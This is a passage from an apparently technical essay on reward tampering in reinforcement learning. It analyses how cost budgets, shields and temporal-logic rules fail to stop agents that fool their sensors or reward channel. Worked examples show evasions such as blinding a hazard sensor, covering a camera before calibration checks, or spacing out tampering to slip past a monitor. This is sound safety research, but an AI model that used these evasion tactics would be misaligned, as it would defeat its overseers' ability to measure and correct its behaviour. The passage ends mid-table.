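In the first two environments, the agents earned high rewards but had poor hidden scores. On the island, they learned good policies but broke the safety constraint many times while learning. This result is only weak evidence about constrained methods, because neither algorithm could use the distance to the water, whereas a multiplier method or a safety layer could have.

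More training also affects the two cases differently. Entering the water ends the episode before the agent is rewarded for reaching the goal, so an agent that maximises reward eventually learns to avoid the water. Leike and colleagues point out that robustness problems generally correct themselves in this way, while specification problems do not. In the garden, a better learning algorithm will find the bucket sooner and stay there more consistently.

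Another environment shows that an agent can learn not to damage its own workings if the damage shows in its reward. The agent can drink whisky for 5 points on its way to gold worth 50, but drinking makes it act at random 90% of the time, so it takes much longer to reach the gold. Rainbow learned to drink the whisky because its update rule values each action as if the agent could act perfectly afterwards. When Leike and colleagues switched to a rule called Sarsa, which values actions according to how the agent actually behaves, the agent learned to avoid the whisky. The same change would not help in the garden, where the damage never shows in the reward.

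### What a high score shows about tampering

A high score on a constrained benchmark is evidence that an algorithm can learn a task while keeping a given cost near its limit. Such an algorithm would be useful against tampering if someone could supply a cost signal that reliably detected it. The scores also show how much reward an agent may have to give up, and the training curves show how often the agent may break the rule before learning to follow it.

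The scores do not show whether an agent would tamper if it could. Suppose Safety Gym's goal task included an object that carried no cost and made the robot appear to reach a new goal at every step. A robot that stayed next to this object would earn a huge return at zero cost. Under the ranking rule of Ray and colleagues, it would rank above every robot that drove to the real goals, and in CRAX it would count as a win. Both suites measure success by the same reward that the agent receives, so neither would detect the tampering.

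Adding a cost of 1 for each act of tampering would not be enough with the usual budget. An agent with a budget of 25 could tamper once in every episode without exceeding it, and one act may be enough. In the gridworld with rocks and diamonds, for example, a single step onto the wrong tile changes the reward for every later step. The budget for tampering would have to be zero or close to it, and the agent would have to stay within it during training as well.

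A hidden performance function would expose the robot beside the false goal, but only because the designer put the object there and knew what it did. Leike and colleagues note that each of their performance functions is specific to one environment and may not work for other versions of the same problem. They also warn that a test suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove there is none.

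## Can a cost function name tampering before anyone has seen it?

A cost function can rule out tampering actions that its designer has thought of. It doesn't rule out others, because a constrained agent can take any action with a cost of zero, however badly that action corrupts the reward. A budget for physical harm can make tampering more attractive than it would be with no constraint.

### What the guarantees cover

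If the cost function assigns no cost to a form of tampering, an agent could tamper that way at every step and still meet a budget of zero for expected total cost. Shields and safety filters likewise depend on what the designer specified as unsafe. The safety proofs behind these methods don't depend on the intended reward, so they hold whether pressing a button in a garden starts a sprinkler or makes dry tomatoes look watered.

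Increasing the multiplier on a cost of zero does not help, because the penalty is still zero. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a small example of this with a learned cost model. The agent has a cost budget of zero and chooses between a safe action with no reward and an unsafe action with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The model's data never included the unsafe event, so it predicts no cost for either action. Real violations drive the multiplier up without limit, but the agent keeps choosing the unsafe action. The growing multiplier is at least a warning sign, but when tampering is unlabelled, the recorded cost is also zero, so the multiplier never rises.

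### When the designer knows the route

Designers sometimes know how an agent could cheat. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests this case with a simulated cleaning robot on a five-by-five grid, with dirt in four cells and a disposal bin in another. The robot can vacuum up one piece of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover dirt with a rug. The observed reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the cells that do not look dirty, while the intended reward counts the pieces that reach the bin. Covering dirt is a form of input tampering, much like holding a picture in front of a camera.

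The two approaches got almost the same score from the sensor. Over 20 random layouts, a handwritten policy that only covered dirt scored 24.0 and delivered no pieces, while an honest one scored 23.9 and delivered 3.6 pieces on average. Osei then trained a standard learning algorithm on the sensor's reward, with one fixed layout. The robot learned to cover dirt and delivered nothing.

For the constrained version, Osei added a cost of 1 each time the robot covered dirt and a cost of 1 if it ended the episode still carrying a piece. With the multiplier fixed at 2, covering a piece raised the sensor's count by 1 but incurred a penalty of 2, so the robot no longer gained by doing it. The trained robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces. Its final run still had a cost of 1, which must have come from a piece it picked up and never delivered.

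This cost function has an unusually strong property. On every run,

rise in the sensor's count = pieces delivered + total cost.

Each piece of dirt the robot handles ends up in the bin, under a rug or still on board. All three outcomes raise the count by 1, and the last two also incur a cost of 1. With a hard limit K on the total cost, the count could therefore rise by at most K more than the number of pieces delivered to the bin. Osei proved this but trained with the fixed penalty and did not test a hard limit.

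The equation needs a complete list of the ways to fool the sensor. Suppose the robot could also raise the count by U by smearing the lens, at no cost. Then

rise in the sensor's count = pieces delivered + total cost + U,

and even a cost limit of zero would put no limit on U. Osei avoided this problem by building an environment with known exploits and writing the cost function to match them.

The penalty alone was also not enough to teach the robot the honest task. Delivering a piece takes a long sequence of correct moves, which rarely happens by chance, so Osei mixed demonstrations of honest deliveries into the training data. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's intended reward fell back towards the unconstrained robot's.

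### How a safety budget can encourage tampering

The delivery robot from earlier had a fast route and a careful route, and its expected cost could not exceed 2. Suppose it can also stay where it is and feed its location sensor a false position. The cost function assigns no cost to this because nobody has thought of it.

| Option | Observed return | Cost | Intended return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast route | 10 | 3 | 10 |
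| Careful route | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| False position | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Without a constraint, the robot always takes the fast route and never tampers, because 10 is more than 8. The budget allows the fast route on only two thirds of runs, at an average cost of 2. The false position is the best choice for the remaining runs, so the robot tampers a third of the time. Its observed return is ⅔ × 10 + ⅓ × 8 ≈ 9.33. The multiplier settles at 2/3, where the fast route and the false position both score 8 after subtracting the weighted cost, and the careful route scores only 5.33.

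The intended return is 6.67, compared with 8 for the honest mixture of the two routes. But the designer sees only a policy that stays within its budget and an observed return above 8, so the tampering looks like an improvement. The constraint is still satisfied, since the average cost falls from 3 to 2.

A tighter budget makes the tampering worse:

| Budget | Share of runs with tampering | Observed return | Intended return | Best honest return |
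|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | One third | 9.33 | 6.67 | 8 |
| 1 | Two thirds | 8.67 | 3.33 | 6 |
| 0 | All | 8 | 0 | No honest route is within budget |

A seemingly stricter limit of 2 on every run, rather than on the average, has an even worse effect. It rules out the fast route, and the robot then always chooses the false position over the careful route.

In general, let an honest policy have observed return R_h and cost C_h, and let a tampering policy have R_t and C_t. At price λ, the agent prefers tampering if

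λ(C_h − C_t) > R_h − R_t.

A constraint therefore makes tampering more attractive when it restricts the agent (λ > 0) and tampering has a lower cost than the honest policy. Whether the agent then tampers depends on how much observed return it would lose by doing so. In the example, switching to a lower-cost honest route loses 2 units of return for each unit of cost saved. Extending that trade-off from the careful route to zero cost gives a return of 4. With a budget of 2, the robot tampers if the false position is worth more than 4, whereas without a constraint it would have to be worth more than 10.

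In the bottom row of the table, no honest route is left. *The Troy Moment* (2026) creates a similar situation for language model agents by giving them tasks they cannot complete by legitimate means. The premise is that an agent that keeps optimising after the legitimate route is exhausted may start looking for loopholes.

Suppose the designer discovers the false-position trick and gives it a cost of 1, counted against the same budget. The robot then tampers on half of its runs instead of a third, because tampering uses up budget that would have allowed fast deliveries. Its intended return drops to 5. At a cost of 1.9 it tampers on about 91% of runs, and it goes back to the honest mixture only when the cost exceeds 2. A separate cost for tampering, with its own budget of zero, avoids this problem, but either way the designer has to know about the trick first.

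### Two worlds with the same observed rewards

In general, an agent cannot work out from experience, without labels, which rewards are false. Everitt and colleagues proved this in 2017 with their mirror-world theorem, which they called a no-free-lunch theorem. It applies to corrupt reward MDPs, which are ordinary MDPs with a corruption function C_s that maps the intended reward to the observed reward.

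The proof that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy runs as follows:

1. The mirror world's corruption function is C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x), so an intended reward of 1 − r there looks the same to the agent as r does in the original.
2. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds. Over t steps, a policy with intended return G in the original has t − G in the mirror.
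3. Let M and m be the best and worst possible intended returns in the original world. The best return in the mirror world is t − m. The policy's regret is M − G in the original and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror.
4. These two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. Choosing the world where M − m is largest completes the proof.

For example, a house robot can spend each of 100 steps in the shower or baking cakes, and it observes a reward of 1 either way. In one possible world, the shower short-circuits the sensor, so the true reward is 0 for showering and 1 for baking. In another, the true rewards are reversed. A robot that showers for 70 steps loses 70 units of true reward in the first world and 30 in the second. Splitting the time equally loses 50 in both, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss.

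Everitt and colleagues also looked at much easier worlds, where only a few states are corrupt, high rewards are common, and the agent can go to any state and stay there. They found that in some cases the agent can still lose almost everything with just two corrupt states. With 100 states that might be corrupt, the loss can be 0.99 per step. This applies even to an agent that tries to maximise the intended reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence. It settles on the state that looks best, but that state has the lowest intended reward in some world that fits all its observations.

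### Which information helps

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so the only evidence about a corrupt state comes from the state itself. Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent can learn all the intended rewards if it can observe each state's reward either from a state that is certain to be free of corruption, or from more than 2q states when at most q are corrupt. In the second case, most of the observations are guaranteed to be right. For example, the house robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether showering is a good use of its time. An agent that learns only from the reward of its current state meets these conditions only if nothing is corrupt.

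Without such information, an agent can limit its losses by choosing at random among many states with high observed rewards, instead of choosing the state with the highest. This works if corrupt states are rare among them. In the easy worlds, if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the best version of this method loses at most about 0.06 per step.

A cost signal also provides extra information, but most cost signals don't help here. Suppose the house robot has a cost for bumping into furniture. The cost is the same in a world and in its mirror image, so the same policies are within budget in both. The proof then works as before, with M and m as the best and worst returns among those policies. The robot can't learn whether the shower reward is real from its collision measurements, however accurate they are.

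Now suppose the cost is 1 wherever the observed reward differs from the intended one. In the first world showering has a cost and baking does not, while in the mirror world the reverse is true. The robot can then tell the two worlds apart, and a budget of zero keeps it out of the corrupt state. The theorem therefore stops applying to the extent that the cost signal separates corrupt states from healthy ones. Whoever writes the cost function has to supply that distinction, because the agent cannot learn it from its rewards, and the agent must also be unable to corrupt the cost signal.

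### Are prohibitions easier to specify than goals?

Critics say that constraints only move the specification problem, because someone still has to write the cost function. Part of the reply from Ray and colleagues is relevant to tampering. They conjectured that dividing a task into things to do and things not to do would make safety requirements easier to learn and to transfer between tasks.

*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence on both halves of this conjecture. It compares two ways to learn from an expert who obeys an unknown constraint, either by inferring a separate cost function or by inferring a correction to the reward. The upper bound on the number of samples needed is larger for the cost function by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. This counts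 against the idea that prohibitions are easier to learn.

There is stronger support for the claim that cost functions transfer to new environments more safely than reward corrections do. Suppose an unsafe path has a reward of 2 and a safe path has a reward of 1, and the expert takes the safe one. A correction of −1.5 on the unsafe path explains this choice. If the rewards in a new environment are 2.5 and 0.5, the corrected values are 1 and 0.5, so the agent takes the unsafe path. A hard ban on the unsafe state still works there, because no reward can outweigh it. In four gridworlds, the transferred corrections led to unsafe policies, while the transferred cost functions led to safe ones. However, the proof covers only situations that are forbidden in both environments, so it does not apply if the agent learns a ban on the bucket in one tomato garden and can hang a photograph in front of the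 camera in another.

For tampering, the reply is strongest where the equipment stays the same. Kim, Swamy and colleagues, in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a kitchen robot that should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Similarly, a rule against writing to the file that contains the reward code is easy to state and applies to every task that uses the file.

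The reply is much weaker for input tampering. A cost function has to express "do not deceive your sensors" in terms of states and actions, which is harder than it is for "do not strike a human". Striking a person always involves contact with a body, but a bucket on the head, a rug over the dirt and a false GPS position have no physical feature in common. They all depart from what the designer intended the sensors to register, which is how Everitt and colleagues defined input tampering in 2021. The rule applies to any set of sensors, but someone has to work out what violates it for each new set.

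Recognising cheating is hard even after it has happened. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) sorted the ways to exploit rewards in programming tasks into 54 categories, not all of which are tampering. They tested whether language models could detect such exploits in 517 records of agents at work. The best model, GPT-5.2, detected 45% when it judged records in isolation and 63% when it could compare them with others. Newer models may do better, but the test was easier than writing a cost function in advance, because the exploits were already in the records.

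Designers often add a constraint only after discovering the exploit it is meant to prevent. *AI Finds A Way* notes that when an agent gets round a task through a glitch, designers usually fix the bug or enforce a constraint they had left implicit. They can find exploits earlier by searching for them deliberately. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one language model, the Hacker, to get high scores from a reward model while a second model, the Auditor, tries to detect exploitation. A penalty keeps the Hacker's language close to normal. This kind of search can label an exploit before any deployed agent uses it, but only if the Hacker finds it.

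### Lucky bans and broad bans

A cost function sometimes blocks tampering by accident. Suppose the false-position trick has an observed return of 12, but the robot has to cross a busy loading bay to reach the transmitter, at a total cost of 5. An unconstrained robot would always tamper. With a budget of 2, the robot could tamper on at most a quarter of its runs, taking the careful route on the rest, for an observed return of 7.5. The honest mixture has an observed return of 8, so the robot does not tamper. The designer only wanted to protect people in the loading bay, so the cost function stops preventing tampering once the robot finds a safe way to the transmitter.

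A broader ban meant to cover unknown tricks can also block useful actions. A rule against changing what the sensors receive would stop a robot from turning its head, and a rule against anything that makes every tomato look watered at once would exclude a sprinkler as well as the bucket. Yue and colleagues point out that blocking everything an expert did not do is a trivial way to stay safe but sacrifices performance.

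Constraints that an algorithm learns from examples can also be too broad. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) transferred constraints from one simulated robot to two others. With constraints from two baseline methods, the new robots earned less reward than robots trained without regard to the constraints, apparently because the baselines had banned too many actions. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) identified one cause. From safe demonstrations, an algorithm learns to avoid every state from which the demonstrator could no longer escape failure, which can be a much larger set than the failures themselves. If the demonstrator was a clumsy vehicle, a more agile one using the same constraint will keep further from obstacles than it needs to.

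A ban that is too broad can also encourage the tampering it was meant to prevent. If it excludes the delivery robot's fast route, the robot's best honest return falls from 10 to 6. Any trick the ban misses is then worth using if its observed return exceeds 6, rather than 10.

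## Can a temporal-logic property express the integrity of the reward channel?

Temporal logic can express several rules against tampering, but they differ in who can check them and whether a shield can enforce them. Consider three:

- No-write rule: the agent never writes to the reward register, the place in memory that holds the observed reward.
- Correct-reward rule: the observed reward always equals the intended reward for the true state.
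- Task-only rule: the agent's actions affect its reward only through the task.

The no-write and correct-reward rules are ordinary safety properties, but checking the correct-reward rule requires knowing the facts that tampering puts in doubt. The task-only rule compares different runs of the system, so a shield that monitors a single run cannot check it.

### Never writing to the reward register

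As a formula, the no-write rule is

G ¬write,

where "write" holds whenever an action of the agent changes the reward register or the code that fills it. An operating system can evaluate this fact because it controls access to memory. A shield can enforce the rule in the same way as the one about mud and carpet.

In their 2021 definition of reward function tampering, Everitt and colleagues use a set of state–action pairs to represent the conditions under which the reward code should work. Staying inside a fixed set is a safety property. In their gridworld with rocks and diamonds, an unrestricted agent does best by setting the rewards for both to +1 and then collecting everything. A shield that enforces G ¬flip, where "flip" marks the two tiles that change the rewards, removes this option.

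The agent could still walk around the user to avoid correction. A designer could prevent this with

¬deliver W user,

where "deliver" means that the agent pushes a rock or diamond into the goal area, and "user" means that the agent is on the user's tile. The operator W ("weak until") means that the left side holds until the right side does, or forever if the right side never does. The agent then cannot deliver anything before it has met the user. This is also a safety property, because one early delivery is enough to violate it.

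The labels have to show who or what makes a change, because the reward code writes to the register at every step and people may need to correct the code during training. A rule that the reward function never changes would block those corrections as well as tampering.

The model also has to include every way the agent can write to the register. The Super Mario bug can be exploited with ordinary moves, none of which looks like a write. The shield blocks the move that would trigger the write if the model includes the bug, and otherwise permits the whole sequence. Memory protection that checks the write itself does not need a model of the moves leading to it, as long as the agent cannot switch the protection off. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most defences.

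Even perfect protection of the register does nothing about false inputs. An agent with a bucket over its head never touches the register.

### Requiring the reward to be correct

The correct-reward rule is

G (observed = intended).

The integrity of the reward channel is a safety property because the first wrong reward violates it. An experimenter with a simulator can check it. The code that Leike and colleagues published for the tomato garden tracks both the reward the agent receives and the true reward. On every step the agent spends outside the bucket, an assertion halts the program if the two differ.

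Outside a simulator, checking the formula requires the true state and the intended reward. If a monitor could compute the intended reward, the designer could send it straight to the learning algorithm and would not need the formula.

Part of the rule is easier to check. A protected copy of the original reward code can recompute the reward from the same input, which would expose a rewritten reward function but not a false input. This is because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, engineers can run reward code on any input they like, but the function from the world to that input is harder to query, since its argument is the state of the world.

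The boat-race exploit also breaks the rule, though it involves no tampering. So does ordinary sensor noise, so a practical version would need to tolerate some noise.

Shields can allow for ordinary sensor errors. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends assuming that sensors fail with some probability, since it is too optimistic to ignore failures and too pessimistic to assume that sensors always fail. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, apply this idea to systems that use a neural network to recognise their state. Their method has three steps:

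1. Start with a shield that works when the true state is known.
2. Use labelled data to estimate how often the network gives each output in each true state, with a confidence interval for each rate.
3. While the system runs, keep track of the probability distributions over true states that fit both the intervals and the observations so far. Permit an action only if, under every one of them, the original shield would allow it with probability at least β.

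For example, suppose a robot is equally likely to be in a safe cell or next to a hazard, and its location sensor reports that it is in the safe cell. If the sensor's error rate is between 1% and 3%, the report has a 97% to 99% chance of being right. With β = 0.95, the shield permits a move that is safe only from the safe cell.

The guarantee holds only if the true error rates lie within the intervals. Each rate applies to a particular state, so a new policy does not change it, but an agent that tampers with its sensor does. If the agent makes the sensor always report the safe cell, the error rate next to the hazard becomes 100%. The intervals would account for this only if someone had treated "sensor altered" as a separate state and collected labelled data in it.

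### A shield in the tomato garden

In the code by Leike and colleagues, the garden has 28 floor cells, 13 of them with tomatoes, and each watered tomato earns 0.02 per step. The bucket is in an alcove that can be entered only from the top right floor cell, directly below it. Each watered tomato has a 5% chance of drying out at each step in the code, but a 3% chance in the paper.

Suppose the designer labels the alcove "bucket" and writes G ¬bucket. The agent can always choose a move that avoids the alcove, so the winning region contains all 28 floor cells. Each cell has four moves, and of the 112 combinations of cell and move, the shield blocks only moving up from the cell below the bucket. The agent can still reach every tomato, and the most it can earn honestly is still 13 × 0.02 = 0.26 per step.

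Now suppose nobody has thought of the bucket, and the designer uses the correct-reward rule instead. The shield has no access to the true state, so it calculates the "intended" reward by counting watered tomatoes in the agent's own image. In the bucket, this image shows a watered tomato on every floor cell, including the bare ones. Both the reward code and the shield therefore count 28 tomatoes. If eight tomatoes are watered when the agent enters, as at the start of an episode, the average results are:

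| Steps in the bucket | Tomatoes really watered | True intended reward | Observed reward | "Intended" reward calculated by the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The shield never detects a violation because it compares the reward with a second value calculated from the same false image, so the two always agree.

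Thirteen tomatoes can never earn more than 0.26, so a simple plausibility check, G (observed ≤ 0.26), would detect the bucket's effect immediately without any knowledge of the true state. This works only because the code also shows tomatoes on bare floor, which pushes the observed reward above 0.26. If the bucket made only the 13 real tomatoes look watered, the observed reward would be exactly 0.26 and the check would miss the tampering.

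A monitor could then look for implausibly long runs of full reward. When all 13 tomatoes are watered, the chance that none dries out in the next step is 0.95¹³ ≈ 51%, so the chance of ten such steps in a row is about one in 800. A rule against ten full rewards in a row would rarely affect an honest agent. But it would also forbid a working sprinkler, and an agent could evade it by leaving the bucket for one step in ten.

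### Comparing one run with another

The task-only rule is meant to distinguish a sprinkler, which changes the tomatoes, from the bucket, which changes only the image. It is a form of noninterference, a concept from computer security that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. Secret users of a computer do not interfere with public users if the public users would see the same things whatever the secret users did.

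Plain noninterference between the agent's actions and its reward would be too strict, because an agent that cannot affect its reward has nothing to learn. The property has to allow actions to affect the reward through the task. In Everitt and colleagues' diagrams, this influence runs from the action through the state of the task to the reward, while tampering takes a different route.

LTL formulas describe one run at a time. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) presented HyperLTL, which adds names for runs. In this logic, ∀π means "for every run π", ∃π means "for some run π", and a subscript shows which run a fact belongs to. The task-only rule becomes

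∀π. ∀π′. (reward_π = reward_π′) W (task_π ≠ task_π′).

This means any two runs must give the same rewards for as long as their task facts are the same. In the garden, the task facts are which tomatoes are actually watered.

Suppose the agent walks to the cell below the bucket in two runs without touching a tomato, and the same tomatoes dry out at the same times. It then moves up into the bucket in one run, while in the other it moves right, bumps into the wall and stays where it is. Seven tomatoes are watered in both runs, but the reward is 0.56 in the bucket and 0.14 outside, so this pair violates the rule. Turning on a sprinkler would not violate it, because that would change the tomatoes as well as the reward.

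The three rules give different results for some familiar cases. For the boat race, the table lists the boat's position and direction as task facts.

| What the agent does | No-write rule | Correct-reward rule | Task-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrites the reward register with a false value | Violated | Violated | Violated |
| Enters the bucket | Satisfied | Violated | Violated |
| Turns on a working sprinkler | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
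| Steps back and forth in the boat race | Satisfied | Violated | Satisfied |
| Turns its head, so that its camera shows less mess | Satisfied | Violated | Violated |

The task-only rule matches the narrow definition of tampering except when the robot turns its head. To allow for head turns, a designer would have to write the sensors' intended range of variation into the formula. The rule requires the true task facts for both runs, but not the intended reward.

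### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies exactly which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a system run. According to the summary by Basin (2012), every such policy is a safety property of individual runs. Whether a run complies must depend only on its sequence of actions, and a compliant run must never include anything bad. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues likewise restrict their shields to the safety part of LTL, which makes the computation manageable. A shield that substitutes actions can still base its decisions only on the current run.

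The task-only rule is a property of sets of runs, not of individual runs. It is violated only when two runs with the same watered tomatoes have different rewards. A single run with seven watered tomatoes and a reward of 0.56 does not violate it, because the reward code might always give 0.56 for seven tomatoes.

Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term "hyperproperty" for requirements on sets of runs. Their examples include secure information flow and limits on average response time in service agreements. The expected-cost budget of a constrained MDP is also a hyperproperty, because no single delivery shows whether the average cost is within budget. Learning algorithms can work with such a budget because they estimate the average from many runs.

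*Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2022) studies monitors that track several runs and correct the system's outputs. A monitor must ensure that the runs together satisfy the formula, and it may change the outputs only when it could not otherwise guarantee this. If a fixed number of copies run side by side, an algorithm can work out when the monitor has to step in. Training episodes usually come one after another, with no fixed limit on their number, and in that setting the problem is undecidable in general, so no algorithm solves every case. But the paper gives an algorithm for safety properties, and the task-only rule is a safety property in this wider sense, because two finite pieces of behaviour are enough to show a violation.

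Even so, a monitor could enforce the rule by making an honest reward match a corrupted one. Suppose the agent spends its first episode in the bucket and receives 0.56 while seven tomatoes are watered, with no earlier run for comparison. In the next episode the agent stays outside, the same tomatoes are watered, and the honest reward is 0.14. The monitor cannot change a finished episode, so the only reward that satisfies the formula is another 0.56. The rule only requires rewards to be consistent, so a designer also needs at least one run known to be honest.

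Comparable runs are also rare in a random environment. If the agent leaves eight watered tomatoes alone, two independent episodes have about a 45% chance of matching for one step and a 0.04% chance of matching for ten. A simulator can avoid this by using the same random numbers in both runs.

### Running two copies in a model

A designer can also make the comparison before training through self-composition, which joins two copies of a system into a larger one whose state is a pair of states, one from each copy. A rule about two runs of the original system then becomes an ordinary rule about one run of the larger system. Schneider's *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* describes how this lets engineers check hyperproperties with tools they already use to verify industrial designs.

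In a model of the garden, such a tool would search for two runs in which the tomatoes are in the same condition but the rewards differ, and it would find the move into the bucket. The designer would only have to list the facts that make up the task, without labeling the bucket as tampering in advance. After deciding which run has the correct reward, the designer could block the move with an ordinary shield.

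This is the most promising use of temporal logic against unlabelled tampering, but it requires a model that describes how the bucket alters the image, even if nobody has recognised this as a way to cheat. If the reward channel is software, the program itself can supply much of the model, but someone has to build the model for cameras, light and people.

The combined system can also be very large. The agent's 29 possible positions and the 13 tomatoes, each watered or dry, give 237,568 states. Two copies together have about 56 billion pairs of states, so checking even this small garden would need a simplified model or an efficient search.

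### Learning under hyperproperties

Recent algorithms can train agents to satisfy hyperproperties, but they do not prevent violations during training. *HypRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) gives the example of a firefighter and a medic in a small grid who must put out every fire and rescue every victim while staying close together. The medic may not enter a burning cell until the firefighter has put out the fire. The formula for these requirements has the form ∀τ. ∃τ′, meaning that for every path the firefighter takes, some path for the medic meets them all.

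HypRL replaces "some path" with a function that chooses the medic's path from the firefighter's. It then scores how well the two paths satisfy the formula and uses the score as the reward, so standard learning algorithms can train to increase the probability of satisfying the formula. If HypRL were used to prevent tampering, this score would itself become part of the reward channel. Hsu and colleagues also note that existing multi-agent shields handle only formulas that begin with ∀ and contain no ∃. The task-only rule has this form, but it still requires comparing runs.

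Other researchers train agents for opacity, meaning that an observer cannot work out a secret from what it observes. *Information-Theoretic Opacity-Enforcement in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) measures opacity by conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the secret that remains after the observations. Its algorithm maximises this uncertainty subject to a constraint on total return. *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses the same measure for secrets such as the state of a task.

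Reward integrity requires something close to the opposite of opacity, since the reward should reveal the state of the task. It should reveal nothing further about what the agent did. Conditional entropy could measure how far a noisy reward departs from these requirements. *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems* (2026) notes that standard formulations often assume an intruder who only observes. Opacity theory would need to be extended to cover an agent that tampers, because tampering changes the channel.

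In 2017, Leike and colleagues suggested, but did not test, an information-flow penalty for the absent-supervisor gridworld. The penalty would be proportional to the estimated mutual information between the agent's actions and the supervisor's presence, which measures how much one reveals about the other. If the mutual information were zero, the agent would behave the same way whether or not the supervisor was present, which is another noninterference requirement.

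### Stricter rules for a single run

A designer can replace the task-only rule with a stricter one that a monitor can check on a single run. The simplest such rules are access rules, which list who may read or change each part of the system. They can also depend on what has happened so far, so a robot might be allowed to clean its camera before an episode but not during it. Basin gives history-based access rules as an example of what Schneider's monitors can enforce.

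Chong's *Language-Based Security* notes that access control restricts who can obtain information but typically not what happens to it afterwards. The reward channel has a similar gap at its input, because a rule that only the camera may supply images does not stop a robot from changing what is in front of the camera.

Taint tracking marks every value that the agent controls as tainted, along with anything computed from a tainted value. The monitor then keeps tainted values out of the reward register. It needs to observe only one run, but the method overestimates influence. For example, the product of a tainted number and zero still counts as tainted, even though it is always zero.

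In the garden, strict tracking would block watering, because watering a tomato changes the camera image and therefore the reward. If the designer allows actions to affect the reward through the camera, the agent can water tomatoes, but it can also use the bucket.

Keeping the agent away from sensitive equipment can also block useful actions. Suppose the designer knows only that something near the top wall interferes with the camera, and so bars the agent from the whole top row of floor cells. This keeps the agent out of the bucket, but it also puts six of the 13 tomatoes out of reach. Once those six have dried out, the most the agent can earn without tampering falls from 0.26 to 0.14 per step. Blocking only the bucket did not lower this maximum.

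A temporal-logic property can require regular sensor inspections. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) presents a method that enforces timed tasks throughout training, such as periodic visits to a charging station. The method requires known limits on the robot's speed, disturbances and the speed of any moving target. A designer could use a similar rule to send a robot every 50 steps to a calibration point where a separate device checks its camera. This would limit how long a covered lens goes unnoticed, but the robot could uncover the lens just before each check.

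### When the reward comes from people

An agent that learns from people's ratings has to influence those people. They need to see its work, and the agent may have good reason to ask what they want or point out a fault they missed. A rule that the agent must never affect its ratings would forbid all of this.

The task-only rule is also too strict here. Suppose a robot cleans a kitchen equally well in two runs, but in one of them it tells the user about a cracked glass. The user can reasonably give that run a higher rating, even though the kitchen is in the same state. A designer could add honest information to the permitted routes:

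∀π. ∀π′. (rating_π = rating_π′) W (task_π ≠ task_π′ ∨ information_π ≠ information_π′).

Someone would then have to decide which messages count as honest information and which are flattery, pressure or deception. An agent that seeks honest information can still cause harm, and Everitt and colleagues give the example of one that forcefully interrogates its user to learn more about their preferences. People may also rate the same work differently on different days, so their ratings could violate the formula without any manipulation.

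Rules about the delivery of feedback are easier to state. In another hypothetical case from Everitt and colleagues, an agent receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and designs its own update, which always gives the maximum reward. The rule

G (update → signed)

requires every update to carry the manufacturer's digital signature. It prevents this trick as long as the agent cannot obtain the signing key or bypass the check. It does not prevent the agent from persuading the manufacturer to sign a bad update.

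### Verdict on each rule

| Rule | Kind of requirement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never writes to the reward register | Safety property | Enforceable by a shield whose model includes the register and every path to it. It does not cover false inputs. |
| The observed reward equals the intended reward | Safety property | Useful for testing in a simulator. Elsewhere, it requires the answer that the designer is missing. |
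| The agent affects its reward only through the task | Hyperproperty | The closest match to tampering. A designer can check it in a model that includes the sensors, but a shield cannot enforce it from one run. |
| The agent affects people's ratings only in legitimate ways | Hyperproperty | Not enforceable until someone can label legitimate influence. Signatures and access rules protect only the delivery of feedback. |

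## What if the safety signal itself can be tampered with?

A cost signal reaches the learning algorithm through sensors, code and wires, just as a reward does. An agent under a cost budget therefore learns to keep the measured cost low. If it can do so while giving up less reward by interfering with the measurement than by avoiding harm, training will reinforce the interference. Shields, safety layers and filters have a similar weakness when they rely on readings that the agent can change.

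*REALab* calls the usual premise that an agent cannot alter the feedback it learns from the "secure feedback assumption". It defines feedback as any information that guides learning, which would include a cost signal. Its platform can store a number as the distance between two blocks. Moving one block corrupts the number only temporarily, but moving the other, the base block, shifts every later reading. If the blocks stored a cost of 1 per collision, pushing the base block the right distance once could make all later collisions read as 0.

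### Blinding the hazard sensor

Suppose the delivery robot has a sensor that measures its cost, and can cover this sensor before taking the fast route. Covering it takes a little time, which lowers the return from 10 to 9. The budget is still 2.

| Option | Return | Measured cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
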